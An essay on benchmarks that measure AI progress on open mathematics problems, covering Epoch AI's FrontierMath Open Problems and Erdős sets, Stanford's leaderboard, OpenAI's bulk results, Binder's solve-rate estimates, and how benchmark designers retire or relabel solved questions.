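In the June 2026 copy of Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions*, nine models had produced 281 answers that passed the automated checks, but experts had confirmed only 11, which solved ten questions. OpenAI's o3 Pro had 75 passes and four confirmed answers, while GPT-5 had the most passes, 88, and no confirmed answers.

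GPT-5's answers may all be wrong, but it seems more likely that experts had not checked most of them. The leaderboard also included none of 2026's leading models. The count of 10 solved questions out of 500 is therefore weak evidence of how long the questions would stay unsolved by current AI. It may be low as much because few people were available to mark the answers as because the questions are hard.

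### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI avoided that bottleneck in its Open Problems collection by choosing problems whose solutions a computer can check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23. A program can quickly test any polynomial that a model proposes, even though no known search method could find one that works. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the model must supply an algorithm, which the program tests on unsolved cases too large for brute-force search.

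Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a program can confirm that a proposed object has the right properties but cannot confirm that no such object exists. The collection therefore favours problems that involve constructing objects, especially in combinatorics and number theory. Some programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. Epoch AI tests the programs on similar problems with known solutions.

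The pilot came out on 27 January 2026 with 14 problems, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* page. Contributors guessed that the best-suited mathematician would need from a week to ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving one. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved none of the problems. They sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

By 1 May, three months later, AI had solved at most one problem, according to the resolution of Metaculus' forecasting question *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*. Then two of the best-known problems were solved within days of each other in August. Six and a half months after the pilot, a team of mathematicians working with AI solved the M23 problem, which Epoch AI had rated a major advance. A team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668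 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. That problem had been in the collection for less than six months.

Epoch AI's change log does not give a running total of solved problems, and they are hard to count. At first, Epoch AI credited AI only if the AI had clearly contributed the core ideas. It listed the M23 problem as solved by people because the team could not separate its own reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI, and applied it to several.

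Solutions were also not the only reason that problems left the collection. Epoch AI removed five others between March and mid-September:

- It dropped two because their checking programs might not recognise a correct solution. One was a famous question about knots that Epoch AI had presented at launch as a potential breakthrough.
- It dropped another because it was no longer confident that a solution small enough to check exists.
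- It decided that the last two were not significant enough. AI had already produced solutions to both.

One of the last two was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, which Epoch AI had celebrated in *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI may well have been right about its significance, but judging a problem's significance after AI has solved it makes AI's record look weaker. At least four of the problems have solutions that involved AI, and two of those no longer count.

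The collection grew to 50 problems in July, so the number of unsolved problems rose even as models and mathematicians solved some. Epoch AI does not report percentage scores for the collection, because it retires solved problems and later models would therefore attempt a different set.

### Success rates on open problems

Announcements of solved problems rarely mention how many others the AI failed to solve. The Erdős benchmark from Adamczewski and Bloom avoids this by giving every system the same 68 problems and the same budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, in which Astra solved three more. Those attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

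Of the five problems, Astra solved two on every attempt, one on two attempts out of four, and the other two on one attempt out of three. None of the other 63 was solved. The collection looks durable for now, but requiring computer-checkable proofs makes it harder than the mathematics alone would. After an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, translating the proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code.

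In a larger test in October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The full solutions come to about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate depends heavily on which problems are included.

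*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) measured the change over a much longer period. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts, then counted how many of the most-mentioned ones had been solved.

| Rank | Solved per year, 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
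| 31–100 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

At a constant rate of 1% a year, half of a set of problems would be solved in 69 years, compared with about 14 months at 60%. Binder's rate is much higher than the success rates on the Erdős benchmark partly because Binder counts every solution, however much effort it took. Binder estimates that solving the Navier–Stokes problem took $2.7 million of computation, 9,000 times the Erdős benchmark's budget per problem.

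Benchmark designers can no longer safely assume that a famous open problem will outlast any benchmark, as they reasonably could until 2025. A question that people can answer may be solved by a model sooner than an open problem, but someone can at least confirm that it has a solution.

### Relabelling solved questions

Researchers in automated reasoning and optimisation have kept unsolved problems in their test libraries for decades. TPTP, a library of problems for programs that prove theorems, rates each problem from 0 to 1 by the share of leading programs that fail to solve it. A rating of 1 means that all of them fail. MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, labels each problem easy, hard or open, where open means that nobody has yet established the best solution. The maintainers of both libraries update these ratings and labels as programs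 improve, and a solved problem can stay in the library.

Epoch AI retires its solved open problems instead, because a future model could look up the published solution. This is less of a concern for conventional theorem provers and optimisation programs, which don't learn from papers. The Erdős benchmark keeps solved problems, but Epoch AI suggests comparing later models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

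For a benchmark with a hidden answer key, such as MADQA, relabelling solved questions makes more sense than retiring them. Once several models can answer a reserved question, the designers can relabel it as active and keep it in the test, so total scores remain comparable. They would need to record when a model first solved each question, which tools it had and how many attempts it made. They could then publish the number of questions still unsolved after each major release, and start writing new ones before that number nears zero.
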